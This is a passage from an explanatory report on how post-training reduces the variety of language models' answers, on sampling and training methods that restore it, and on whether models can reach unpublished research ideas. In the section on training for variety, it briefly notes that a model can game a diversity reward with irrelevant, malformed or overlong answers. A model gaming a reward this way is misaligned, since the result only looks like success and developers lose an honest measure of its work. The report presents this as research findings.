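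Real models sometimes resemble the third case. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions on a six-point scale while playing people from different countries. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other on average, but at only 0.47 with people's ratings. The lighthouse stories described earlier are another example.

The river looks more like the second case. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, some 2,500 years ago, so the models may be reflecting what people write. But a metaphor can be very common without being the choice of 80% or 90% of people. To find out whether the models exaggerate its popularity, researchers would need many people to answer the same request without asking a chatbot first.

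## Why training narrows a model's answers and what widens them

If post-training rewards answers that people find familiar, a popular metaphor can become nearly universal in a model's answers. Post-training can also narrow the answers by having the model imitate examples that resemble each other. The model's default answer is a guide to the training community's consensus only in the first case, because rewarding familiarity exaggerates what the community already favored, while imitation replaces it with whatever the examples contain.

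### Rewarding the familiar

In preference training, people rate or compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers they would rate highly. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a model that chases reward alone can drift into strange text. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting probability of answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi(y)$ its new probability and $r(y)$ its reward. Training then tries to maximize

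$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This means that $r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ must have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

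$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof of this result and notes that every answer with a nonzero probability at the start still has one at the end. If all the answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers don't earn the same reward, because raters prefer familiar text. They use the base model's own probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

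$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

plus a term that doesn't depend on the answer. Since $\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\ln\pi_0(y)\right)$ equals $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, the solution becomes

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor cancels, so training raises each probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales the results. Any positive $\alpha$ therefore makes common answers more common.

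Suppose a base model chooses among five equally good endings for a story, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so the exponent is 3.

| Ending | Base probability | Cubed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.72 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.0156 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Fifth | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Effective number | 4.1 | | 2.3 |

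The effect is the same as sampling whole endings at a temperature of one third. The model can still produce the fifth ending, but a user who wants a 95% chance of seeing it must ask roughly 2,100 times instead of 59.

To test whether raters favor familiar text, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models.

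The preference is probably real, although a clearly organized answer might be both more probable and more helpful. How much narrowing it causes is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues measured log probability per token, but $\alpha$ in the formula multiplies the log probability of the whole answer, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token answer. With $\beta=0.1$, using 0.57 as $\alpha$ gives an exponent of 6.7. Dividing 0.57 by 100 first, to convert it for a 100-token answer, gives an exponent of 1.06, which would barely change the model's answers.

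Training may narrow a model's answers even if raters don't prefer the familiar. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model toward a single outcome, and that the penalty only resists this. By the formula, if $\beta=0.1$ and one ending earns 0.2 more reward than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by more than seven.

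### Imitating narrow examples

Before preference training, most models go through supervised fine-tuning, where they learn to imitate example answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what an answer is about from how well it is written. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of polished endings to the mystery novel, nearly all of which convict the lodger. The model learns to write polished endings, but also to convict the lodger, whom only 10% of readers suspected.

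Their best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which they fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Since the sets were the same size, the number of topics in them must have caused the difference.

Springer and colleagues also compared released models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants wrote less varied stories than smaller assistants. The NoveltyBench study had already found this pattern among assistants. Springer and colleagues suggest that a larger model fits its narrow examples more closely. But the released assistants had also been through preference training, so this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the narrow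 examples.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the lighthouse stories. Sharpening keeps equally good answers in the same order of likelihood, so it can't make a rare one the most likely. Lighthouse stories didn't dominate the training examples either. In OLMo 3's training data, Hamilton and Mimno found the 11 recurring words in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference training and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. They suspect that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which would leave a lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

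### Which stage does the damage

The term "mode collapse" comes from earlier generative models, and *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the loss of variety in language models as analogous. In November 2022, the pseudonymous researcher janus applied the term to OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The model was far more confident and less varied than its base model, and the article's original title wrongly attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

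*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected janus's earlier assumption that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more narrowing in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied answers than base models. janus's observations of narrowing were sound, but they pointed to supervised fine-tuning as the cause.

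*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the most informative study since then. It tested 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. The Think versions were trained on reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct versions were also trained on a broader set of examples. The RL-Zero versions skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly with checkable rewards. The table also includes a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, in which models from another family, Tulu 3, wrote poems.

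| Share of the base model's variety left | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 46% | 24% | |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than any later stage in every model that went through it. This weakens the claim that raters' taste is the main cause of the narrowing, because supervised fine-tuning does not use preference ratings. But preference training still halved the remaining variety in Tulu 3 and removed a large share of it in Olmo 3 Instruct.

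Olmo 3's Instruct version started from the Think version after supervised fine-tuning. Training it on broader examples restored much of the lost variety, which fits the explanation by Springer and colleagues. The Think version lost little variety in preference training, probably because it had little left by then.

Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how well one model family's base model could predict another family's stories. The stories became 9% easier to predict in one family and 25% easier in the other, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, although the test used only ten prompts. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage in OLMo 2. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety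 and preference training reduced it. The training data seem to matter more than the stage.

Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers chat systems use to label speakers also narrow a model's answers, even at a high temperature.

Some of the variety that training removes consists of errors, so losing it isn't always bad. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. For stories, the effective number of different outputs fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the wording became more varied. A language model acting as judge still preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

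Narrowing is most harmful when a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues had each model answer each question 16 times and took its most frequent answer. This made all the models less accurate than using a single answer, because it favored the misconceptions.

### Raising the temperature

If preference training cubes the probabilities of answers, a temperature of 3 would undo it only for answers of one token. In longer answers, temperature acts on each token separately, and the errors accumulate. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to tokens that ruin the text, a 200-token story has only a 13% chance of avoiding all of them.

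In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 14 models. They found good alternative tokens scattered among nonsense far down the models' rankings, so no cutoff could keep all the good tokens and exclude the bad ones. A higher temperature moved probability away from the top-ranked tokens, but much of it went to the nonsense. When the researchers used a judge model to remove the bad tokens from the first two steps, the answers became more varied than with any ordinary cutoff. The models therefore already contained good alternatives that normal sampling rarely reached.

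In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how more random sampling affects the diversity of acceptable answers from an open OpenAI model. They counted an answer as acceptable only if its quality exceeded 95% of the model's usual average on that prompt. With a temperature of 3 and sampling limited to the top ten tokens at each step, the diversity score rose from 2.4 to 3.3 for chat but fell from 5.3 to 3.1 for stories. More extreme settings left almost no acceptable stories.

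### Asking for several answers

Asking a model for five jokes at once gives more variety than asking for one joke in five separate requests, because the model can avoid repeating jokes that are already in its context. Verbalized sampling also asks for the probability of each answer. The idea is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set.

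Zhang and colleagues found that this increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In Tulu 3 after preference training, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 24% for a direct request. Human raters also saw the difference, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
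|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The basic method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and asking for too many answers at once lowered it further. Versions that had the model reason first or continue over several turns improved quality in the larger models.

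Later tests found less benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many correct answers and let them give up to 100. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct answers when asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. Geng and colleagues also found that asking for a plain list often beat more elaborate methods once they had tuned the list's length. A user who only wants more variety probably doesn't need to ask for probabilities.

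### Adding randomness from outside

Models are bad at choosing at random. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tests one remedy, which is to put a different random string in each prompt and tell the model to use it for any random choices. But when writing a story, the model then has to turn meaningless characters into a decision about the story, and it can easily fall back on its usual choice.

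Geng and colleagues instead have the model list the decisions that shape an answer, then list options for each decision in turn. A random number generator picks one option before the model moves on to the next decision. For the mystery novel, it might pick the sister as the murderer, and the model would then list motives that suit her. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) adds randomness more simply, by picking one of several optimized system prompts at random for each answer.

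When Claude Opus 4.8 gave 256 answers to each chat request, the dice method produced 7.1 times the diversity of direct requests. About 55 answers from the dice method were as diverse as 256 from plain lists, and about seven were as diverse as 256 from random strings. When the model picked from its own lists without dice, the diversity score fell by half because the model picked options near the middle more often.

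Quality stays roughly the same in these comparisons, at least according to a language model judge. The main drawback is that each answer takes several rounds of listing and planning, so needing fewer answers does not reduce computing proportionally. The quality scores also call for some caution. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that their trained judges could reliably tell a story from a scrambled copy when asked which was better, but when asked which was more creative, one judge chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

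### Using a base model or several models

A base model isn't narrowed by post-training, but it is unreliable and often fails to follow the request. The RL-Zero models are a compromise. Their stories were essentially as varied as the base model's but no better, winning about half of the comparisons between the two.

The loss of quality matters less if something can check the answers. In the tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the base model solved 56% of school math problems on its first attempt, and the finished Think model solved 93%. Given 16 attempts, every version solved between 94% and 97% at least once, so with a reliable checker the base model is nearly as useful as the finished one on problems like these.

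Mixing assistants makes answers more varied if the assistants have different habits. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) proves that the gain grows with the chance that two answers come from different models, which is $1-1/K$ for $K$ equally used models. The gain is relative to the average model in the mixture, so a mixture can still be less varied than its most varied member. The mixture's quality is also an average, so adding a weak model lowers it.

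The average similarities in the multilingual study described earlier, 0.857 within a model and 0.750 between models, allow a rough estimate of the limit. With five equally used models, the expected similarity of two answers is

$$\tfrac{1}{5}(0.857)+\tfrac{4}{5}(0.750)=0.771$$

Adding more models can't bring this below 0.750 unless the new models are more unusual, so a mixture would still be less varied than the people in that study.

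### Training for variety

Developers could also prevent the narrowing. Springer and colleagues did this by adding short tags to the pre-training text for features such as topic, place and action. During fine-tuning, the model learned to write answers that fit given tags, but the researchers kept it from learning which tags were more common in the examples. To answer a prompt, the model first picks tags as it learned to in pre-training, then writes an answer that fits them.

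In their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned one. Average accuracy on standard tests was almost unchanged, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%. But the more varied stories were not always good. In one that they chose as an example, the crime rate soars and then there is "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". The method also requires pre-training a model from scratch, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

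Rewarding variety directly takes fewer resources but is easy to exploit. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) explains that a model can earn a diversity reward with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long answers. It therefore gives the reward only to answers above a quality threshold set for each prompt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare good outcomes earn more. In the ideal case, the model would produce outcomes in proportion to their reward, and equally good outcomes would be equally common.

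### New ideas or rarer old ones

Undoing the sharpening in the five-ending example restores the original probabilities but doesn't add a sixth ending. Some evidence suggests that verbalized sampling does much the same. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the averages closely matched how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of training text. This is a good result for anyone who wants a model to reflect its sources, but someone looking for new ideas gets what the community already wrote, including the parts it wrote less often.

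Combining choices can widen a model's answers further. Five decisions with ten options each allow 100,000 plans for a story, most of which nobody has written. Even if every option is familiar, combining them is the kind of creativity that Howard now accepts models have. Each choice also changes what the model lists next, so the options can become less predictable as the plan develops.

Geng and colleagues report that their method finds "novel modes", by which they mean kinds of answer that the other methods missed. With their method, Claude wrote some horror stories about a Singapore apartment in the second person, which is not a new way to write horror, while all the other methods produced only third-person stories. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings made the river metaphor less common without clearly adding new metaphors.

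A protein experiment in the same study was closer to a practical search. GPT-5.5 wrote descriptions of proteins that might bind to medically important targets, and other programs turned these into structures and predicted how well they would bind. Among the designs that passed the threshold, the dice method gave the widest range of structures. For one target, a protein involved in cancer treatment, it found designs that combined helices and sheets, two common structural elements, while lists and verbalized sampling gave only helices. Nobody tested these designs in a laboratory, and the specialized protein model contributed much of the detail.

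None of these experiments checked whether the additional answers already appeared in the training text. Researchers could check this with Olmo 3, whose training data is public, by collecting the ideas that appear only under wider sampling and searching the data for each one, however it is worded. Such searches often miss reworded ideas, so researchers should also run the same search on the usual answers for comparison.

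## Whether models can arrive at research ideas not yet published

Some researchers ask experts whether a model's ideas are new, rather than searching the training text for them. Others test whether a model can reach an idea that people published only after its training ended. Models do reach some of these ideas, but there is much stronger evidence that they can anticipate a field's direction than that they can change it.

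### Ideas that experts rated as novel

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search for related papers and write ideas on the same topics. A model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 experts scored the ideas without knowing where they came from. Claude's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. The scores for feasibility and overall quality did not differ significantly.

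The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought up their idea just for the study, and on average the researchers ranked their ideas in about the top 43% of all those they had worked on. Reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance about which ideas were best and worst. Gupta and Pruthi later told experts to look for plagiarism in proposals from the same system, and the experts found that many closely matched existing work.

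The system wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic and kept the best. Each prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for something different. Even so, only about 200 ideas per topic remained after Si and colleagues removed every idea whose embedding similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. By the end of the process, hardly any of the ideas the system generated were new.

The figure of 200 may be an undercount. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs by hand, but the 3,000th idea was compared with 2,999 earlier ones. If 0.1% of unrelated pairs passed the threshold by accident, the test would reject 95% of new ideas at that point. The repetition is probably still real, since it fits what other studies found about stories and metaphors.

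In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts'. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, and new reviewers scored the results blind.

| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, as proposals | Experts' ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, carried out |
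|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

From proposal to paper, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. The model's ideas also ended with lower scores on every measure, but with only 43 ideas those final differences could be chance. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, but the papers showed whether it did.

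The fall in novelty scores is odd because the researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, so carrying out an idea did not bring its central mechanism any closer to published work. Papers published in the meantime are an unlikely explanation, since they would have lowered the experts' novelty scores too, and those barely moved. The original novelty scores probably reflected, in part, how exciting a proposal sounded. In the first study, reviewers' scores for novelty and excitement correlated at 0.72.

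Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and both studies covered only prompting methods, so their results are a poor guide to the ideas of current models. But the problem with rating novelty from a proposal remains whichever model wrote it.

### Putting a price on hints

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) use ideas from papers that appeared after the models' training, so they don't need novelty ratings. They want to know how likely a model is to reach such an idea without help. Asking repeatedly until the model produced a match would take far too long, so they give it hints and count each one against it.

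Suppose the target ending of the mystery novel is that the gardener is guilty because he is the doctor's abandoned son. The model generates a question about who the murderer is and assigns a probability to each suspect, including 5% to the gardener. A second model, the guide, has access to the ending and picks the gardener, which takes $-\log_2 0.05$, or 4.3 bits. The model then generates a question about the motive and assigns 10% to the abandoned son. Picking that answer takes another 3.3 bits, for a total of 7.6 bits.

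Without the guide, a model choosing answers at random according to its own probabilities would pick the gardener and the abandoned son with probability 0.05 × 0.10, which is 0.5%, or about $2^{-7.6}$. A surprising answer needs a lot of guidance because the model was unlikely to choose it alone.

In general, if the guide's choices had probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and a judge accepts the final idea with probability $q$, the cost is

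$$K=-\sum_t \log_2 p_t-\log_2 q$$

and Wen and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{model reaches the idea unaided})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right]\;\ge\;2^{-\mathbb{E}[K]}$$

The average is over repeated guided runs. The probability can be higher than the bound because the model might also reach the idea through other questions. The bound holds however clever the guide is, because the guide passes information to the model only by choosing among the answers on offer.

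The model is "unaided" only in a narrow sense, because it still works through an elaborate procedure of questions and probabilities and starts from a ready-made map of deep learning with 3,035 entries. The result is about the range of ideas a model can reach, and doesn't show how it would reply if someone simply asked for a research idea.

One of the target papers introduced SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, reached its central idea as follows:

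| Bits spent so far | What the model had worked out |
|---|---|
| 11.9 | The field is memory and knowledge for language agents |
| 32.8 | The paper presents a library of reusable skills |
| 48.2 | Many agents share the library, and a language model checks what they add |
| 62.0 | A "skill ontology", a map of how skills relate, organizes the library |
| 64.1 | The judge accepts the idea in all three evaluations |

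At 48.2 bits, the proposal passed a looser judge, which requires only the right research direction and a concrete, plausible idea. The stricter judge also requires the paper's central object and the mechanism or principle that defines it. Neither judge requires every detail, so the final proposal passed even though it left out SkillNet's method of creating skills automatically from code repositories.

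### What 87 papers cost

The main test used 87 papers that had topped Hugging Face's daily list of AI papers between May and September 2026. Under the stricter judge, the median number of bits needed to reach a paper's idea was 69.9 for Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Opus 5, 71.6 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for GLM 5.3, whose weights are public. GLM 5.3 would have needed 1,147 bits to reproduce a typical paper's summary word for word, so reaching an idea in any wording is far easier than reaching one particular description of it.

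The closed models differed more on difficult papers. Fable 5.1 needed 104.3 bits to cover 80% of the papers, and Opus 5 needed 141.3. None of the five models tested reached even the general direction of the report on Kimi K3, a language model that combined many new techniques.

Choosing at random among Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra reduced the median to 55.8 bits, which raises the lower bound on the chance of success about 18,000 times. On any one paper, the mixture needs at most 1.6 bits more than its best member, since that member is picked a third of the time. It can do much better overall if different models do well on different papers. When Wen and colleagues combined two runs of Opus 5 on a separate set of 40 papers, the median fell by only 2.2 bits. Using different models is therefore probably more useful here than repeating one, though some of the gain may come from having three attempts.

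In the successful runs of Opus 5, missing keywords took the largest share of the bits, 43.7 of the 72.2 used on an average paper, while finding the field took 11.6. The model usually listed 64 phrases that might name the missing concept. If none was right, it could guess the first two letters and then try phrases that began with them. About a fifth of the keywords needed these letter hints, and each of those keywords took about three times as many bits as one on the original list.

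The missing concepts may still have been in the models' training data. "Ontology" is an old and common word in computer science, but Fable 5 had to pay before placing it in the skill library. Choosing which known ideas to combine may be a larger part of the work than knowing them.

Post-training made a large difference. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share the same base model, but the median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 bits for GLM 5.3. These figures come from the 40 other papers and the looser judge, so they are not comparable with the 69.9 bits for Fable 5.1.

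This result is compatible with the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers. The test requires a model to list many possibilities and give each a probability, so its tendency to favor one answer matters less. The comparison can't show whether the newer GLM has better research ideas or is better at asking useful questions and judging how likely each answer is.

### Is a cheap idea a new one?

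If the idea takes 69.9 bits to specify, the chance of producing it in one attempt is at least $8.8 \times 10^{-22}$. At that minimum, a program writing a million ideas a second would need about 36 million years, on average, to produce it once.

This does not prove that models can't do research. The figure is a lower bound that a better guide or better questions could raise. More importantly, it concerns only one idea, which Wen and colleagues picked in advance. A strong chess player can play good games every day but will almost certainly never play a particular game that someone else has written down. There may be an enormous number of good research ideas, each about as improbable as the target. Wen and colleagues make a similar point. They did not test people, so we don't know whether an expert would need more or fewer than 70 bits.

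The opposite mistake is to treat a model as original because it arrives at an unpublished idea easily. Suppose ten groups are already working on shared skill libraries, while one researcher has an idea that nobody else would consider. A model that predicts the field well should arrive at the skill library easily and at the other idea only with difficulty. A model therefore scores well on the test by predicting what its training community will do next, and it gets no credit for a good idea that nobody publishes.

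The choice of papers strengthens this effect, since a paper has to be popular to top a daily list. Fable 5's proposal for SkillNet compared its skill library to a package registry, a familiar kind of website where programmers share code. Applying that arrangement to agents may be useful, but people who already build both agents and registries would likely think of it themselves.

Anticipating a field takes more than retrieving its published ideas, so these results count against the view that models cannot reach unpublished ideas at all. They fit Howard's revised position, which allows for new combinations of known things. Researchers could test whether the models really anticipate the field by adding decoys, meaning detailed and plausible ideas that nobody has published. If the real papers took at least as many questions to identify as the decoys, the low question counts would show only that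 the models are good at identifying ideas through questions.

These results assume that the models had not read the papers. Wen and colleagues checked this by giving a model only the title of each paper and scoring its description of the contents from 0 to 100. Opus 5 averaged 87.9 for papers listed in November 2025, 52.6 for those listed in December, and 22.7 for the 87 test papers. Wen and colleagues excluded any paper on which a model scored 80 or more. The detailed scores cover Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1, the model with the lowest median cost.

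A model that can't describe a paper from its title may still have learned something about it. But if test papers had leaked into the training data, the earliest ones would probably have been the easiest for the models, and difficulty for the three models together showed no trend over the four months. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result.

### Rediscovering recent papers without hints

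In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for ways to improve two programs for training language models, and built a system that turned each proposal into code and ran it. They noticed incidentally that several proposals closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had not searched for any papers.

Claude models have suggested two ideas that resembled methods in new papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested giving a model's answers a bonus for differing from its other answers to the same question. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested mixing information from the last two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer, the part of a model that relates tokens to each other.

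These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, for the same reason as the fan theories that turned up in computer-written chapters. Three models produced 3,900 proposals, and AI researchers publish a great many papers in three months, so some short proposals would resemble some papers by chance. Si and colleagues treat novelty as outside the scope of their study, and they do not report checking whether the models had seen the papers. The models could also have seen the ideas earlier, because researchers often discuss an idea in public before they release the paper about it.

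If even a few of the matches are genuine, though, they suggest that models can reach new ideas despite the tiny probabilities in *Priced Guidance*. A model may have a minute chance of reaching one chosen paper but a substantial chance of reaching some new paper in a few thousand attempts.

Running the proposals also let the models learn which ideas worked. On a task of training a small model to solve math problems, a search that built on earlier successes raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning method largely by removing parts of the standard one and tuning its settings, so the result was good but the idea was not very new. On the other task, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but people had already reached 2.1 minutes.

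Using reinforcement learning to reward a model for successful experiments had a worse effect on the variety of its proposals. Two simple changes to the training program accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. The average result improved but the best one did not, because the model had learned to suggest safe changes that were easy to code.

### Looking where researchers don't

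In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to find sensible ideas that researchers in a field are unlikely to have soon. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring building blocks, each describing a technique or mechanism, and represented an idea as a set of three blocks.

They trained one small model to score whether a set's blocks could plausibly belong in the same paper, which they call coherence, $C$. Another scored whether some group of existing authors is well placed to combine them. They call this availability, $A$, and estimated it from what the authors had published before. After putting both scores on a common scale, they ranked all 3.35 million possible sets by

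$$F_\beta=(1-\beta)\,C-\beta A$$

A higher $\beta$ moves the search further from what current researchers would propose. The search used $\beta=0.7$, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned the 300 best sets into research proposals.

To test the scores, they rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025 and checked whether the 10,000 highest-ranked sets, less than 1% of the total, included combinations from 2025 papers.

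| Weight $\beta$ | 2025 combinations found | Found and never combined before | Never-combined hits, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 | 2.4 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 | 3.2 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 | 1.3 times |

Artiles and colleagues emphasize that the 762 hits are 35.9 times what chance would give. But in 733 of them, the same three blocks had already appeared together in an earlier paper, so most of the success came from predicting that researchers would return to familiar combinations. For new combinations, the best result was 3.2 times chance, which is still useful but much less impressive.

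As the search moves away from the community, it finds fewer of the community's next papers, as expected, because it avoids the ideas that people are about to have. Some combinations are rare because nobody has thought of them, and others because they are bad. Comparing them with a year of later publications can't distinguish these cases, so a method designed to depart from a community needs some other test of quality.

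In a small blind comparison, ten raters gave the sampler's proposals and those built from blocks Claude had picked the same average score, 4.03, and gave random combinations 3.75. With only ten ideas per method, these scores show little difference in quality, perhaps because Claude wrote up every combination and could make even a random one sound reasonable. An automated system then tried out all the ideas and wrote a report on each. A GPT-5.5 judge ranked the reports on random combinations far below those on the sampler's and Claude's. As in the earlier study, in which people carried out the ideas, the experiments revealed differences that were not apparent from the proposals.

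The sampler's ideas were more varied than Claude's usual ones. When Claude chose building blocks in 300 separate requests, the effective number of different ideas was 56.5, compared with 225.2 for the sampler. When Claude chose all 300 sets in one conversation, the number rose to 197.9. A user could therefore get most of the additional variety by asking for a long list.

During the automated research, Claude's ideas also drifted toward interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Two of its ten ideas focused on interpretability at the start, but eight of the final reports did. None of the sampler's final reports did. Starting a model from an unusual idea may therefore work better than telling it to be original and letting it develop the idea freely.

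The sampler can't produce a concept that isn't in the literature, because it only recombines blocks from existing papers. Two members of the team co-founded a company that develops commercial research-discovery tools, so an independent test would be useful.

### Models that stop at an earlier year

A model trained only on old text offers a cleaner test, because researchers already know what people discovered next. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing whether their model Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, can arrive at later inventions. Their examples include the helicopter, xerography and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They also cite Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

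They have not reported a result for any of these. The closest thing so far is a programming test, in which they gave models trained on pre-1931 text some example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts, the models solved some of the problems. In one, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples, so they show some ability to generalize but fall far short of invention.

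Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text is difficult. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or old books with modern introductions. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers treat a second world war as unlikely. Missing knowledge of one famous event therefore doesn't prove that a model has no knowledge of another. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train the conversational version, so tests of invention should use the base model.

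*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a more systematic check, with questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal leaks. But a correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern account. This matters a lot for science, because a recent description of an experiment from 1905 might include the theory that later explained it.

Other teams have built similar models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists Ranke-4B, a group of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, a series with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a model trained on early physics texts and intended for a later training stage called "discovery RL". The model starts from a separate base model because the standard one includes some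 text from after 1900.

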